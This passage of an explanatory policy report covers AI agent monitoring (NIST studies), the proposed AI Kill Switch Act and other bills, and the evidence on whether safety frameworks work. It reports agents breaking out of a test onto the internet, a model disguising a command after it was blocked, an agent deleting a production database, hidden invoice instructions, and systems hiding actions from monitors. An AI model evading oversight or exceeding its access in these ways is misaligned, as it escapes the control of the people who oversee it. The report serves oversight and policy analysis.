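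Mitiga sells security services to such companies, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The criticism is fair for ordinary deployers but weaker for victims, because existing cybersecurity procedures still apply to a company that an agent has broken into, and the October practices require developers to warn that company. The six agencies' guidance also gives deployers some help. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST may address agents further in later phases.

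### What NIST found missing in monitoring

The frameworks all depend on monitoring, but NIST's own research suggests that nobody has settled how to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table illustrates with examples for the invoice agent.

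| Category | Question | Problem a company might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | A new model version misreads decimal commas |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | The bank's tool fails every afternoon |
| Human factors | Can people understand it and work with it? | Clerks approve payments without reading them |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | An invoice contains hidden instructions |
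| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | The agent deletes records that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Many firms' agents delay the same small suppliers |

The experts said it is difficult to detect gradual changes in performance, collect logs from systems spread over many computers, and recognise deceptive behaviour. Companies also share little information about incidents or their systems' components. Basic questions remain open, including who should monitor, how often, and how much a person should check. Rao and colleagues collected these views but did not test any monitoring method. They describe both best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage.

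NIST's November report on incident management covers a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Ordinary security monitoring may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can still use its tools elsewhere. Investigators struggle to reproduce an incident when the same input can produce different output. Much of the evidence may belong to a model supplier or a cloud company, so participants wanted contracts that guarantee access to it.

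Keeping more evidence increases the risk to customers' privacy, because prompts and tool records may contain their private information. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part for AI systems that cause harm without an attacker. It has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The dispute over mandatory shutdown

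Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) to make shutdown controls compulsory. The bill would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down.

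The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no damage, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended. An operator could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the operator could still go to court.

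Lieu argues that powerful AI systems can resist human intervention and that the government needs clear authority to stop them. Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. A compulsory, tested shutdown procedure might have caught the model version that OpenAI missed in its July shutdown, which supports their case on one point.

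Yet the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test with an unreleased model. The test arguably stopped being red-teaming when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Each year, DHS could revise which companies and systems the law covers, but not what counts as an incident, so closing this gap would probably take an amendment.

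Critics worry about disruption. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that if a widely used model suddenly became unavailable, the work that depends on it could stop overnight. The bill would partly address this by requiring DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, as well as slower steps such as limiting a system's speed, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A company that relies on the model would still need a fallback that it had tested before the order came.

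In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a similar bill that lets the companies decide whether to use the switch. Rand Paul, also a Republican, raised the objection about scope when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection is weaker against the House bill, because its two financial thresholds exclude most medical software. But a prescription service built on a covered model could still lose that model, and patients would then need a physician to renew their drugs.

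Other critics doubt that a universal switch is possible. AI runs on phones, laptops and private networks as well as in data centres, and someone would have to find every copy. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, compared the idea to shutting down the internet globally. The House bill has the narrower aim of letting an operator stop a model it hosts. OpenAI's Control Room already does this for some of the company's research. Such a switch can't stop copies that other people have downloaded.

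The penalties may be too small for the largest companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 days' revenue for a company earning $500 million a year from its model, but about 15% of one day's revenue for a company earning $50 billion. However, DHS could also ask the attorney general to sue.

Narrow permissions reduce the need for a switch. Security specialists interviewed by IT Brew recommend giving each agent its own identity, permissions for one task, and credentials that expire. A runaway agent with a one-hour credential it can't renew loses that access within the hour, even if nobody has noticed a problem. PocketOS's agent could not have used an expired token to delete the database.

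An operator can also steer an agent towards a safer method instead of stopping it, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Steering lets the work continue, but it relies on the agent's cooperation, and when one command was blocked, OpenAI's model disguised it. An operator therefore also needs a working way to stop the agent.

### Where the bills stand

None of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

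| Bill | Main provision | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Shutdown capability, which DHS can order a company to use | In the Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Shutdown capability, with the decision left to the company | Paul's objection blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Audits, and power to suspend a company's AI development | A co-author is rewriting it |
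| Stop Rogue AI Act (House) | NIST standards for identifying and controlling agents | Introduced on 15 September |

The FRONTIER Act might have applied more easily to the July incident, because it covers development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, the bill would also have blocked some state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican partner.

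Lieu wants his bill to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will join the House leadership. In September, President Trump, who would have to sign any bill, dismissed calls for AI regulation.

### Evidence of adoption and evidence of effect

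Much of the available evidence measures whether companies have the controls a framework recommends. ITPro cites a survey by the software vendor Kiteworks, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running agent. The sample may not represent companies in general, and Kiteworks has an interest in the subject. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the other 21% had fewer or smaller incidents.

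Independent ratings have a similar limit. The non-profits SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade AI developers on their safety frameworks and practices. These grades can show that a company has promised very little, but a company can also earn credit for a well-written promise even if the promised safeguard would fail when needed. Audits can go further by testing controls, though only as they stand on the day of the audit.

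Another approach is to check which recommended controls would have prevented past incidents. The table does this informally for five cases, using the October practices.

| Incident | Practice that might have helped | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's deleted database | 1: limit access to the task | The company thought its token was already limited |
| OpenAI's alert on 27 June | 2: severity scores and drills | Staff had an innocent-sounding explanation |
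| OpenAI's failed stop in September | 7: test shutdown before restarting | A switch can pass a test and fail later |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 3: define the agent's boundary | The instructions did not prohibit filling in forms |
| Waymo's queue of requests | None | The cars were following their instructions |

The practices seem to fit the OpenAI case well, but the agencies wrote them after a summer of such incidents, so the fit isn't independent confirmation that they work. The method also leaves out companies that lacked the same control and had no incident, so it can't show how much the control reduces risk.

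Before-and-after comparisons would be better evidence, but none seem to have been published for these four documents. The EU's high-risk duties haven't started, and the October practices are less than two months old. Serious incidents are also too rare at any one company for a reliable comparison. If a company had four in the year before adopting a framework and two in the year after, a difference at least that large in the framework's favour would arise by chance about a third of the time. With 20 before and 10 after, the chance falls to about 5%, but a company with four incidents a year would need five years to record the first 20.

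Better monitoring also increases the number of incidents found. Anthropic found three break-ins only because it reviewed its old test runs. A company that adopts the October practices may therefore report more incidents in its first year, even if its agents behave better.

A binding rule doesn't guarantee protection from losses either. The SEC's market access rule already applied to Knight Capital when it had its losses in 2012. The rule may have prevented similar losses at other brokers, but we can't tell from a single failure.

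The evidence for individual safeguards is stronger, but some of it counts against the frameworks' recommendations. The six agencies' guidance and Article 14's human oversight requirement both include human approval. A company could comply fully with an approval rule and still let most dangerous commands through, as Anthropic's testers did.

Congress could help by paying for investigations. Senator Edward Markey's September bill would create a five-member board, with no power to regulate, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. Over several years, such a board could record which controls were in place in each incident and whether they worked.

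A company can get an answer sooner by planting faults itself. It could assign half of its agent projects at random to the new controls, plant the same harmless faults in every project, and record how many its staff detect and how long it takes to stop the agent each time. If the controls raise the detection rate from 50% to 75%, about 60 planted faults in each half would give the company an 80% chance of seeing a statistically significant difference.
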